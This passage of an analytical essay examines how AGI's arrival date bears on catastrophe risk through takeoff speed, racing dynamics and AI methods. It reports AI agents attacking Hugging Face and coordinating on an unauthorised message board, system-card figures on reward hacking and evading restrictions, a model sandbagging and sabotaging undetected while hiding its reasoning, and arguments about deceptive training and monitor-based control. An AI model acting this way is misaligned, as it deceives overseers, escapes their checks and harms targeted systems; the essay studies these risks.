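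The estimates also affect what AGI in 2029 would imply about takeoff. Davidson guessed that when AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would be speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. If Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7 applied to the pace of research as a whole, takeoff might already have begun, and AGI in 2029 would mean a takeoff of about three years. If the true speedup in 2026 is close to a factor of 1.04, AGI in 2029 would require a much more sudden rise.

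A forecast from January 2023 fits the higher current estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Kokotajlo put a training requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and a hundredfold gap into Davidson's model, which projected that AI would automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with a singularity in mid-2028. On Davidson's figures, automating 32% of the tasks would speed up research by a factor of about 1.6. This match gives some support to short timelines, but current estimates vary so widely that many forecasts would fit them.

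### Why a fast takeoff may be more dangerous

According to Forethought, the most workable plans for preventing an AI takeover use trusted, weaker AIs to constrain stronger ones. The weaker systems help train the stronger ones, monitor their behaviour, protect important computers from attack and do alignment research. If AI abilities rise quickly, the newest AI may be too far ahead of the last trusted one for this to work. Governments and companies also have less time to react and to use human-level AI that they still control.

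People may get little warning from the economy before AI is able to disempower humanity. In 2023 Davidson gave a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first gained that ability, which corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks.

A fast takeoff also makes a short delay less useful. In the more hopeful ending of AI 2027, the leading company slows down for a few months and manages to align its AI. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write an ending that would go well even if alignment needed more time, but had trouble making one realistic.

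Society can adopt AI slowly even if AI's abilities grow fast. Davidson expected that, if AI is aligned, going from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks would take about ten years in practice. Regulation, workers' resistance and ordinary caution would slow adoption. But slow adoption protects better against economic disruption than against a takeover, because misaligned AIs might not wait for permission, and their influence could grow very suddenly once they recognised that together they could take control.

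A slow takeoff has its own dangers because it could prolong the period shortly before superintelligence, when Forethought, like Bostrom, expects the risks of pandemics and war to be unusually high. The risk of war may be highest at some intermediate speed. In a very sudden takeoff, one country might gain a decisive advantage before its rivals thought of attacking, while a very slow one would leave time for treaties.

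Governments might also slow a takeoff that could technically be fast. The AI Futures Project now states that its forecasts assume development goes as quickly as is technically feasible, so a forecaster who expects governments to intervene should give long takeoffs a higher probability than those forecasts do.

These objections weaken the case that fast takeoff is more dangerous, but the argument about trusted AIs still holds against most of them. That argument depends on how far each AI is ahead of the one that checks it, and neither slow adoption nor a quick end to the war risk would narrow that gap.

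### Common cause, mediator or both

Whether takeoff speed is a common cause of AGI's arrival date and its risk depends on which part of takeoff one means. The period that Davidson measures, the last stretch before AGI, is a common cause. Its length helps to determine when AGI arrives, and it affects the risk by changing how long people have to work with capable AI beforehand. If the difficulty of building AGI is held fixed, a slower takeoff brings AGI forward and probably makes it safer, so this effect alone would make early AGI look less dangerous. Differences in difficulty make early AGI look more dangerous, and they probably matter more.

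The period from AGI to superintelligence comes after the arrival date and can't influence it. Two paths still connect them:

arrival date ← ease of improving AI → takeoff after AGI → catastrophe

arrival date → chips available → takeoff after AGI → catastrophe

In the first diagram, an early date is only a sign that AI is easy to improve, and changing the date would not make it easier or harder. In the second, takeoff speed is a mediator, because changing the date would change how many chips the first AGI could use.

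A later arrival could make takeoff faster or slower through the second path, depending on what caused the delay. An earthquake at the chip factories would leave fewer chips for AIs doing research to run on than a ban confined to AI research would. Estimating the effect of the date therefore requires holding the ease of improving AI fixed while letting the stock of chips, and with it the speed of takeoff, vary with whatever moves the date.

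## Who builds early AGI and how hard they compete

If AGI arrives by 2029, one of the companies already spending heavily on AI will probably have built it, with rivals close behind. Many people count this race among the dangers of an early date. It can also be partly a cause of that date, since racing can bring AGI forward, and partly a response to signs that AGI is near.

### Racing as cause and consequence

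Investment affects when AGI arrives because it buys chips, larger training runs and more experiments. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Some of that money would go into data centres even without a race to build AGI, because customers pay to use AI.

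In the earlier example, effective compute grew 15-fold a year, so doubling the budget for the largest training run would bring AGI forward by only about three months. If growth slowed to twofold a year, the same doubling would bring it forward by a year. Sustained competition matters more than a single burst of spending because it keeps budgets growing.

Competition also makes developers less willing to spend months on testing:

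arrival date ← investment ← competition → skipped precautions → catastrophe

Competition up to now is therefore a common cause, since no later delay could undo it.

Investors may not fund this spending indefinitely. Those four companies and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). In a Bank of America survey that November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. A large cut would probably both delay AGI and reduce competition to build it, so a late arrival date would be some evidence of a less competitive industry.

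People also compete harder when they believe that AGI is close. Nobody knows the date yet, so they go by signs such as benchmark scores and revenue. If AGI is easy to build, it arrives early and the signs appear early too:

arrival date ← ease of building AGI → signs of progress → competition → catastrophe

Expectations can also respond to a delay. If an earthquake closed the main chip factories, developers would see that AGI had moved further away and might compete less for a few years. Competition would then be a mediator. But if an unforeseen technical obstacle caused the delay, companies might spend fifteen years believing that AGI was two years off and race the whole time, so a late arrival doesn't guarantee a calm approach.

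Rivals also react to who is ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies, which face legal and reputational risks, but it suggests that the size of a lead affects how carefully people behave. Rivals have longer to catch up if AGI comes later, so the lead partly depends on the arrival date and mediates the date's effect on caution. A developer that reacts to being behind by spending more can also make AGI arrive sooner.

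*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. It rejects the view that AGI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the paper is right, a country that races because it expects its rival to race anyway may help cause the rival to race.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition could make AI more dangerous. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

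The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability. If µ is 3, it can make up for only a third of that gap.

A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

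The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

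se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en),

with complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity lower the safety level.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the result depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to go below s − Δ. It prefers to let the leader win as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, where e is the enmity between teams, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without being overtaken. With an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 20%. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows 40%.

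This formula can help us think about American limits on chip sales to China. To take invented numbers, controls that widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1 would lower the leader's safety from 40% to 30%. The controls have met with real hostility. Washington tightened them days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in November 2026, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

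The paper also considers teams that know only their own capability. The table applies its formulas to a few cases.

| µ | Enmity | Teams | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
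| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

Adding teams generally raises the risk in these cases, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is safest in every case. They thought that real developers in 2013 were close to ignorant, because they knew their own resources but had no idea how hard AI would be to build. That ignorance should fade as AGI gets closer and companies can compare their models. If so, the end of a race is more dangerous than the early part, whatever year it comes.

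Secrecy might preserve some ignorance, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that it can also destroy the trust rivals need to reach an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

#### What the model implies about dates

The model doesn't include time, but it is easy to add. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets capability as how quickly a firm could develop AI without precautions, so c − s is its speed with precautions. If µ = 1, e = 1 and all capabilities are public, the leader's speed equals the runner-up's capability. Raising the number of teams from two to five then doubles the winner's average speed, from 0.33 to 0.67, and raises the disaster risk from 67% to 83%.

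Even with the number of teams fixed, fast winners are more dangerous. A very capable runner-up leaves little room for a large lead, so the leader has to move fast and skip precautions. Someone who learns that the winner's speed was 0.8 should put the risk of disaster at 90%, compared with 60% for a speed of 0.2. But if an accident slowed every team by the same amount, the gaps between them would stay the same, and so would their precautions. The later date would therefore have no effect on the risk, despite the 30-point difference between the forecasts.

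That result depends on leaving out anything people might do with extra time. In the model, safety research makes no progress, and teams choose their precautions only once. Every team has the same enmity towards every other, and no government can intervene. Armstrong and colleagues suggested refining the model with uncertain capabilities, different levels of enmity and a race that unfolds over time.

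Precautions also do nothing in the model except slow a team down. In the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, a commenter objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. *To regulate or not* (2019) models something similar over many rounds of development. Unsafe teams move faster in each round, but the more often they ignore safety rules, the more likely they are to suffer a setback of their own. Recklessness can therefore make a team lose the race as well as win it. How much this discourages recklessness depends on whether carelessness causes trouble before AGI arrives or only afterwards.

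### Who leads in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's January 2026 note, by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, describes the likely competitors if AI research and development becomes fully automated at each of three dates. This automation could come somewhat before AGI.

If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds it first. Governments and most industries still make limited use of AI, the US government has made no major investment in AI safety, and there is no binding international agreement on AI. People who work on AI safety have close connections to the leading companies, which makes it easier for them to get their ideas adopted.

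By 2035, the United States is still more likely to lead, but China has a substantial chance, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leading companies. Society has had a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and AI has been part of ordinary life for years.

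The authors gave separate estimates. A decisive strategic advantage means the power to impose one's will on everybody else.

| Estimate | Author | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States, not China, wins the race | MacAskill | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Some country gains a decisive advantage | MacAskill | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| The United States gains a decisive advantage | Taylor | 85% | 55% | 35% |
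| China gains a decisive advantage | Taylor | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Coup in the United States, if it is dominant | Taylor | 22% | 10% | 7% |

All of these are guesses. The paper describes its appendix as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose simplifying assumptions are too strong, and Taylor calls several of her other entries "illegible guesses". The paper also says that estimates made on a different day could easily have changed which date looked best.

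The estimates still help show how the dangers change with AGI's arrival date. Taylor and MacAskill both estimated the chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all of the world's resources, assuming no AI takeover. Taylor thinks this happens about half the time if China gains a decisive advantage. On her figures for 2027, American coups contribute 0.85 × 22%, or 18.7 percentage points, and Chinese dominance contributes 5. For 2045, American coups contribute 2.5 points and Chinese dominance contributes 25. Her stated totals, which differ slightly from these sums, are 24% for 2027, 20% for 2035 and 25% for 2045. MacAskill's totals for the same years are about 20%, 14% and 20%.

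On both estimates, this danger is about as large at the late date as at the early one, but for different reasons. The later date would itself cause most of the rise in Chinese influence, because a longer wait gives China time to build chip factories. Taylor's estimate of coup risk falls partly because she expects slower takeoff at later dates, but some of that link exists only because a late arrival is evidence that AI is hard to improve. Delaying AGI would therefore lower the coup risk by less than the table suggests.

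MacAskill's drop from 95% to 50% depends heavily on China catching up in chips and expanding its industry faster than the United States. Both are plausible, but the note doesn't estimate how likely they are, and a country that leads today could use the extra years to extend its lead.

#### Fewer contenders, weaker institutions

An early date probably means fewer serious contenders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Hardly any of these projects could pay for the largest training runs today. More of them might be able to if AGI arrives much later, when chips are cheaper. In the racing model, cutting the number of teams from five to two lowers the risk from 54% to 30% when µ is 3, enmity is 1 and capabilities are public. A handful of companies can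 also agree on rules more easily than a large group can.

But if AGI arrives early, governments have less time to prepare, and the few contenders may be almost level, which is the worst case in the model. Overall, Forethought expects a higher risk of AI takeover on short timelines, despite the advantages of a smaller field. That seems reasonable if early takeoffs are also fast. It is less convincing if AGI arrives early but takeoff is slow, because institutions would still have some time to respond and the field would still be small.

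### What 2026 has already settled

The commenter replying to Christiano in 2022 thought that an early singularity would come with less competent governments, weaker coordination and a lower chance of a really useful warning. Enough has happened since then to check part of this, because if AGI arrives by 2029, 2026 was one of the last years before it.

A warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's independent investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but the company only worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's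 agents also got into an Australian government portal and several US government pages, and similar reports about other developers followed, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

Governments have responded mostly with voluntary measures. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release. On 29 September, he and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee to review the audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out.

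Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If AGI arrived in 2027, the auditor and the companies would barely have had time to find and fix a problem under these arrangements.

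Some of the response has legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies and is expected to compel executives to testify. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The United States and China have also started to cooperate. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed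 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

None of this is a binding limit on AI development. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The four largest spenders also barely changed their combined investment plans for 2026, which went from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October, while investigators published their findings on Hugging Face and the companies signed the accord. Fitzgerald attributes the one reduction, at Microsoft, to late deliveries of capacity from other firms.

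The 2022 commenter's prediction therefore looks too pessimistic about warnings and about half right about governments. Forethought's description of 2027 as having no binding international agreements still fits. It is harder to judge whether the Hugging Face attack was a *useful* warning, because it has led to audits and talks but no agreement to slow down.

These observations should also change what forecasters infer from the arrival date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 2022 expected a serious public warning before AGI in 30% of early worlds and 80% of late ones, and thought that having no warning added 10 percentage points to the risk. The chance of no warning would then have added 7 points to their risk forecast for early AGI and 2 points to their forecast for late AGI, making up 5 points of the difference between the two. Now that a warning has happened, those 5 points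 disappear, because the warning came before AGI whether AGI arrives early or late. The same goes for the spending of 2026, which has already taken place whether AGI comes in 2029 or 2045.

The date can still affect what people do after the warning. Legislators would have perhaps two or three years to turn voluntary promises into law if AGI comes in 2029, and nearly twenty if it comes in 2045. They may waste the extra time, particularly if incidents become routine and stop alarming anyone.

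## Which kind of AI an early date points to

If AGI exists by 2029, its developers probably built it from a large language model, the kind of AI that companies already sell. Such a model first learns to predict human text (pretraining) and then improves through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more common. By 2045, somebody would have had time to invent a different method. Some methods may be more dangerous than others, so the date is also evidence about risk in this respect, and an early date may be more reassuring.

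### From the date to the method

Three years is a short time to invent a new method and build AGI with it, and companies have little reason to take that risk while language models keep improving. If AGI still doesn't exist in the 2040s, language models probably fell short in some way, and the expected slowdown in the growth of computing power would by then have made progress depend more on new ideas.

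Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* roughly estimates the wait for a new paradigm using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted nine years will probably last about nine more. In the rule's usual form, a method that is *a* years old has a *t*/(*a* + *t*) chance of being overtaken within *t* years. The transformer dates from 2017, so the chance of an equally important invention is 25% by 2029 and 68% by 2045. For a change as large as deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the chances are 16% and 54%.

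A new method could appear by 2029 without producing the first AGI, so the share of early AGIs that use one should be below 25%. But Astral Codex Ten uses the calculation to argue that the wait for a new method might be short. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because developers had to scale up first, and now they have the computing power. If language models stalled, according to the post, companies would be confused for a few months before finding a replacement among ideas they already had. AGI in the early 2030s could then come from a new method, and a late AGI could still be a language model delayed by a ban or a chip shortage.

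### Why today's methods might be safer

Forethought expects more takeover risk on short timelines, but it considers the safety of current methods the most convincing argument that the risk is lower. Language models learn a lot about human values from text, which makes it relatively easy to train them to act on those values. An AI trained only to win at StarCraft, a strategy video game, would lack that knowledge.

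Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is far more pessimistic than Forethought, but his *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) explains why learning from text might help. In pretraining, a model learns to write what people write in similar circumstances. People who write kindly are seldom hiding a plot, so a model that imitates them probably isn't either.

Byrnes uses partly made-up numbers for a hard mathematical proof to illustrate how much of a model's ability comes from imitation. An untrained model would have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing the proof. Pretraining raises that to 0.1%, training on ratings of the model's answers raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Measured in factors of ten, pretraining supplies about 95% of the improvement.

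Current models also write out much of their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating or deception, which they couldn't do with an AI that reasoned only in numbers.

Existing safety research is also about these models, and some of it works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the gains carried over to a benchmark that the AI systems hadn't used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the AI systems human researchers' ideas to start from didn't improve the results.

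A model 4.7 times larger takes about 22 times as much compute to train, assuming training compute rises with the square of model size. At the fivefold yearly growth assumed earlier, compute would increase that much in about two years. That would be encouraging for AGI in 2029 if the same held for the largest models. But the experiment covered failures that public benchmarks can already measure, and an AI that behaved well only while being measured would be a different problem.

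### Byrnes's later and more dangerous method

Byrnes doesn't expect language models to become AGI. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) predicts that AGI will come from a new method that uses the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain, probably 5 to 25 years after the post appeared in June 2025. AGI in 2029 would be earlier than that, which would suggest that language models had been enough.

An AI built with the new method would learn by reinforcement, without imitating anyone. Byrnes gives the example of seeing someone queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already want some. A brain-like AGI could similarly understand kindness perfectly and have no wish to be kind. Its wishes would come from its reward function, the code that scores its behaviour. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that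 would stop the AGI from trying to kill everyone.

Byrnes also expects a very fast takeoff. He thinks the new method would go from looking irrelevant to AGI to producing superintelligence in zero to two years, with at most about 30 person-years of research. AI 2027 assumes millions of person-years for a similar gap. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system would take something like one gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the computation that went into leading language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of groups could then build one, and governments that monitored only large data centres would miss most of them.

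On this view, AGI could arrive late and still need very little computation, because the delay came from a missing idea. Takeoff would then be fastest in worlds where AGI arrives late, the opposite of what most of the simulations suggest. Byrnes still prefers that AGI come later, other things being equal, because alignment researchers are making progress but are nowhere near ready.

A commenter on the first post, apparently Greenblatt, objected that a weak and inefficient version of the method would come first. Developers would run it on large clusters and combine it with language models, so it would probably automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Even in Go, computers took many years to go from the level of weak human players to that of the best. The objection seems strong on the question of speed, since developers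 would have good reason to combine a promising method with one that already works.

The reply is weaker on motives, because human text would make a hybrid safer only to the extent that it still shaped the hybrid's behaviour. In a comment on the second post, Greenblatt added that several safety techniques should transfer easily to other kinds of machine learning, including training on human feedback and studying models' internal workings. Byrnes is especially doubtful about using weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones. If an AI has spent six months learning to run a new company, a weaker supervisor can't judge one of its decisions without repeating much of that learning.

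### Will the advantages last until AGI?

An AGI built from a language model in 2029 might also resemble the models of 2025 much less than its origin suggests. Byrnes argues that language models could reach AGI only by relying far more on reinforcement learning and continuing to learn as they work, and that both changes would remove the reasons for thinking them safe.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that 57% of a pretrained model's behaviour is sincerely nice, 3% is nice only until the model can gain by betraying people, and 40% is rude or incoherent. Training on human ratings removes the 40%. It can't distinguish sincere from conditional niceness, because they look the same, so they then make up 95% and 5% of the model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks then rewards whatever succeeds, including deception, and the 5% grows. Better training might slow that growth,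 for instance by fixing tasks that a model can pass by cheating, but Byrnes doesn't know whether better training could stop it. The later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* still describes this kind of reinforcement learning as a "thin layer", which suggests that most of the growth he fears is yet to come.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two successive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the more capable GPT-6 Astra. In the first test below, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier way to get the answer by attacking a system outside the task.

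| Result | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the system outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Showed awareness of being tested in those coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The first row covers reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the developers didn't intend. OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face attack, which happened while its agents were working on similar problems. It didn't train Astra on copies of the test, though it did penalise cheating on other tasks. The improvement is evidence against the idea that more capable models must cheat more, though it covers only one generation of models.

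The last row makes the others harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. When OpenAI left out the coding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But a model can notice a test without writing that down. According to the AI news site Transformer, Apollo also evaluated Astra and concluded that, because of Astra's awareness of being tested, its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

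Astra's reasoning has also become harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected too. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper calling written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" safeguard, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

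This matters for the coding result in the table, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour there by judging the models' written reasoning. Astra had 34 serious flags and Sol had 73. If the monitor was less than 47% as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, Astra misbehaved more often. Nobody has shown so large a drop in detection in ordinary use. The hacking test measured what the models did, so the improvement there is harder to attribute to missed misbehaviour.

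Even if developers keep building language models, they could lose the ability to read the models' reasoning. OpenAI's Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of their reasoning between written words. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that several safety experts were alarmed mainly by the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

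Readable reasoning therefore looks the least likely of the three advantages to last until 2029. The benefit of human text looks more likely to last, because most of these models' abilities still come from pretraining, but that benefit would shrink if reinforcement learning became the main source.

A later method might also be safer than today's. Byrnes points out that programmers would write a brain-like AGI's reward function directly, whereas evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly, through drives such as hunger. He thinks the human genome builds in compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code. If researchers worked out what those lines do, they might be able to give an AGI something similar. But he warns that people developing new methods already advertise them as "controllable" or "robust". He thinks they are sincere but mistaken,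 so a late AGI might be less safe than its reputation suggests.

### When the forecast difference is too small

Easy AGI and fast takeoff make the difference between forecasts for early and late arrival larger than the effect of the date itself. The choice of method for building AGI can reduce that difference, as an example with invented numbers shows.

The risk is 15% if AGI comes late, takeoff is slow and developers use today's methods. An early date adds 8 percentage points because people have less time to prepare. A fast takeoff adds 10 points, and it happens in 60% of early worlds and 30% of late ones. Developers use a new method in 10% of early worlds and 60% of late ones. We assume for now that moving the date would change neither the speed of takeoff nor the method, so moving it earlier always adds 8 points.

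| Extra risk from a new method | Risk if AGI is early | Risk if AGI is late | Forecast difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 points | 28.4% | 14.4% | 14 points |
| None | 29% | 18% | 11 points |
| 4 points | 29.4% | 20.4% | 9 points |
| 6 points | 29.6% | 21.6% | 8 points |
| 15 points | 30.5% | 27% | 3.5 points |

If all methods are equally risky, fast takeoff makes the forecast difference 3 points too large. A new method that adds 4 points of risk offsets 2 of those points, and one that adds 6 offsets all 3. If the new method adds 15 points, the forecast difference is less than half the harm from lost time, so treating it as the effect of the date would badly underestimate what a delay could achieve. Beyond 22 points, late AGI looks more dangerous than early AGI even though extra time still helps. Beliefs of this kind could explain forecasts like sbowman's in 2022, in which the risk was highest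 at late dates. A new method that is safer than today's exaggerates the forecast difference further.

Byrnes's view of takeoff would shrink the difference again. If fast takeoffs were as common in late worlds as in early ones, the 3.5-point difference in the last row would fall to 0.5 points.

A delay could also change which method produces AGI, making the method partly a mediator. For example, a limit on large training runs would hold back language models but hardly affect researchers who test new methods on small runs. In the last row, new methods are 50 percentage points more common in late worlds than in early ones. Suppose such a limit would itself cause 20 of those points. The change of method would then add 3 points of risk, reducing the delay's net benefit from 8 points to 5. If a delay held back new methods as much as language models, the net benefit would stay at 8 points.

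## How much of the forecast difference is due to time

Forecasters gave a risk for each period, so calculating the yearly fall in risk requires choosing a date within each one. The midpoints are mid-2027 for 2025–2029, the start of 2035 for the 2030s and the start of 2050 for 2040–2059, so using them gives gaps of 7.5 and 15 years. On Metaculus, the risk falls by 22 percentage points over the first gap, or about 2.9 points a year, and by 12 points over the second, or 0.8 a year. Lifland's estimate falls by only about 0.7 points a year over the first gap.

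McAleese guessed that each year of alignment work lowers the risk by about one point. If so, 7.5 extra years would lower it by 7.5 points, which is about a third of the first Metaculus drop and one and a half times Lifland's. The table repeats the calculation for other answers to the 2022 poll.

| Forecast | Fall per year, 2025–2029 to 2030s | Share explained at one point a year | Fall per year, 2030s to 2040–2059 | Share explained at one point a year |
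|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 2.9 | 34% | 0.8 | 125% |
| Kokotajlo | 2.0 | 50% | 1.7 | 60% |
| Greenblatt | 1.6 | 63% | 0.7 | 136% |
| Median vote | 1.2 | 83% | 1.3 | 79% |
| Lifland | 0.7 | 150% | 0.3 | 300% |
| Grace | 0.1 | 750% | 0.2 | 500% |

A share above 100% could mean that the forecaster thinks each extra year lowers the risk by less than a percentage point, or that they expect worlds where AGI arrives late to be more dangerous in other ways, which offsets part of the benefit of the extra time. For Grace, the first explanation must be at least partly right, because she puts the risk from early AGI at 12%, and a reduction of one point a year would bring it to zero by 2039.

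These shares depend heavily on the guessed rate. A one-point drop from McAleese's starting risk of 50% is 2% of that risk. If the risk keeps falling by 2% of its current value each year, time still explains about a third of the first Metaculus drop, but only 61% of the second instead of 125%. If it falls by 5% a year, as Bostrom assumed in one of his examples, time explains 73% of the first drop.

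The dates are uncertain too. Someone who expects AGI soon would probably expect a 2030s arrival to come early in the decade. If their average date for that period were the start of 2033, the Metaculus drop would be 4 points a year, and time would explain only a quarter of the drop. McAleese was also writing about superintelligence, while the forecasts are about AGI, which could come years earlier.

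Comparing medians can also mislead, because the median can change by an amount that no individual predicts. Suppose three voters estimate the risk from early and late AGI at 70% and 30%, 60% and 50%, and 20% and 20%. The median falls from 60% to 30%, but none of the three thinks the risk falls by 30 points, and their average fall is about 17. To separate the effect of time from other factors, we need each person's estimates for different arrival dates.

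### Holding difficulty and takeoff fixed

A forecaster could estimate the risk from early and late AGI in each type of world, then average the differences, weighted by how likely they currently think each type is. With two levels of difficulty and two of takeoff speed, they would have to estimate eight risks and three probabilities (the fourth follows from the others). Adding competition and the method used to build AGI, each with two levels, raises this to 32 risks and 15 probabilities. Few people would make that many estimates carefully, so forecasters would have to pick the two or three facts that matter most and accept some error from leaving out the rest.

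This approach assumes that the forecaster has found all the important common causes and hasn't held any mediators fixed. Takeoff speed is partly a common cause and partly a mediator, so it is better to hold the ease of improving AI fixed instead.

The forecaster also has to imagine every combination, including strange ones. If AGI is easy to build but doesn't arrive until 2045, for instance, something like a ban or a war must have delayed it. Medical researchers have a similar difficulty when nearly everyone with a severe illness is treated, because they have few untreated patients for comparison. If forecasters have to invent a reason for the delay, they might as well specify it from the start.

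### Asking about a specified delay

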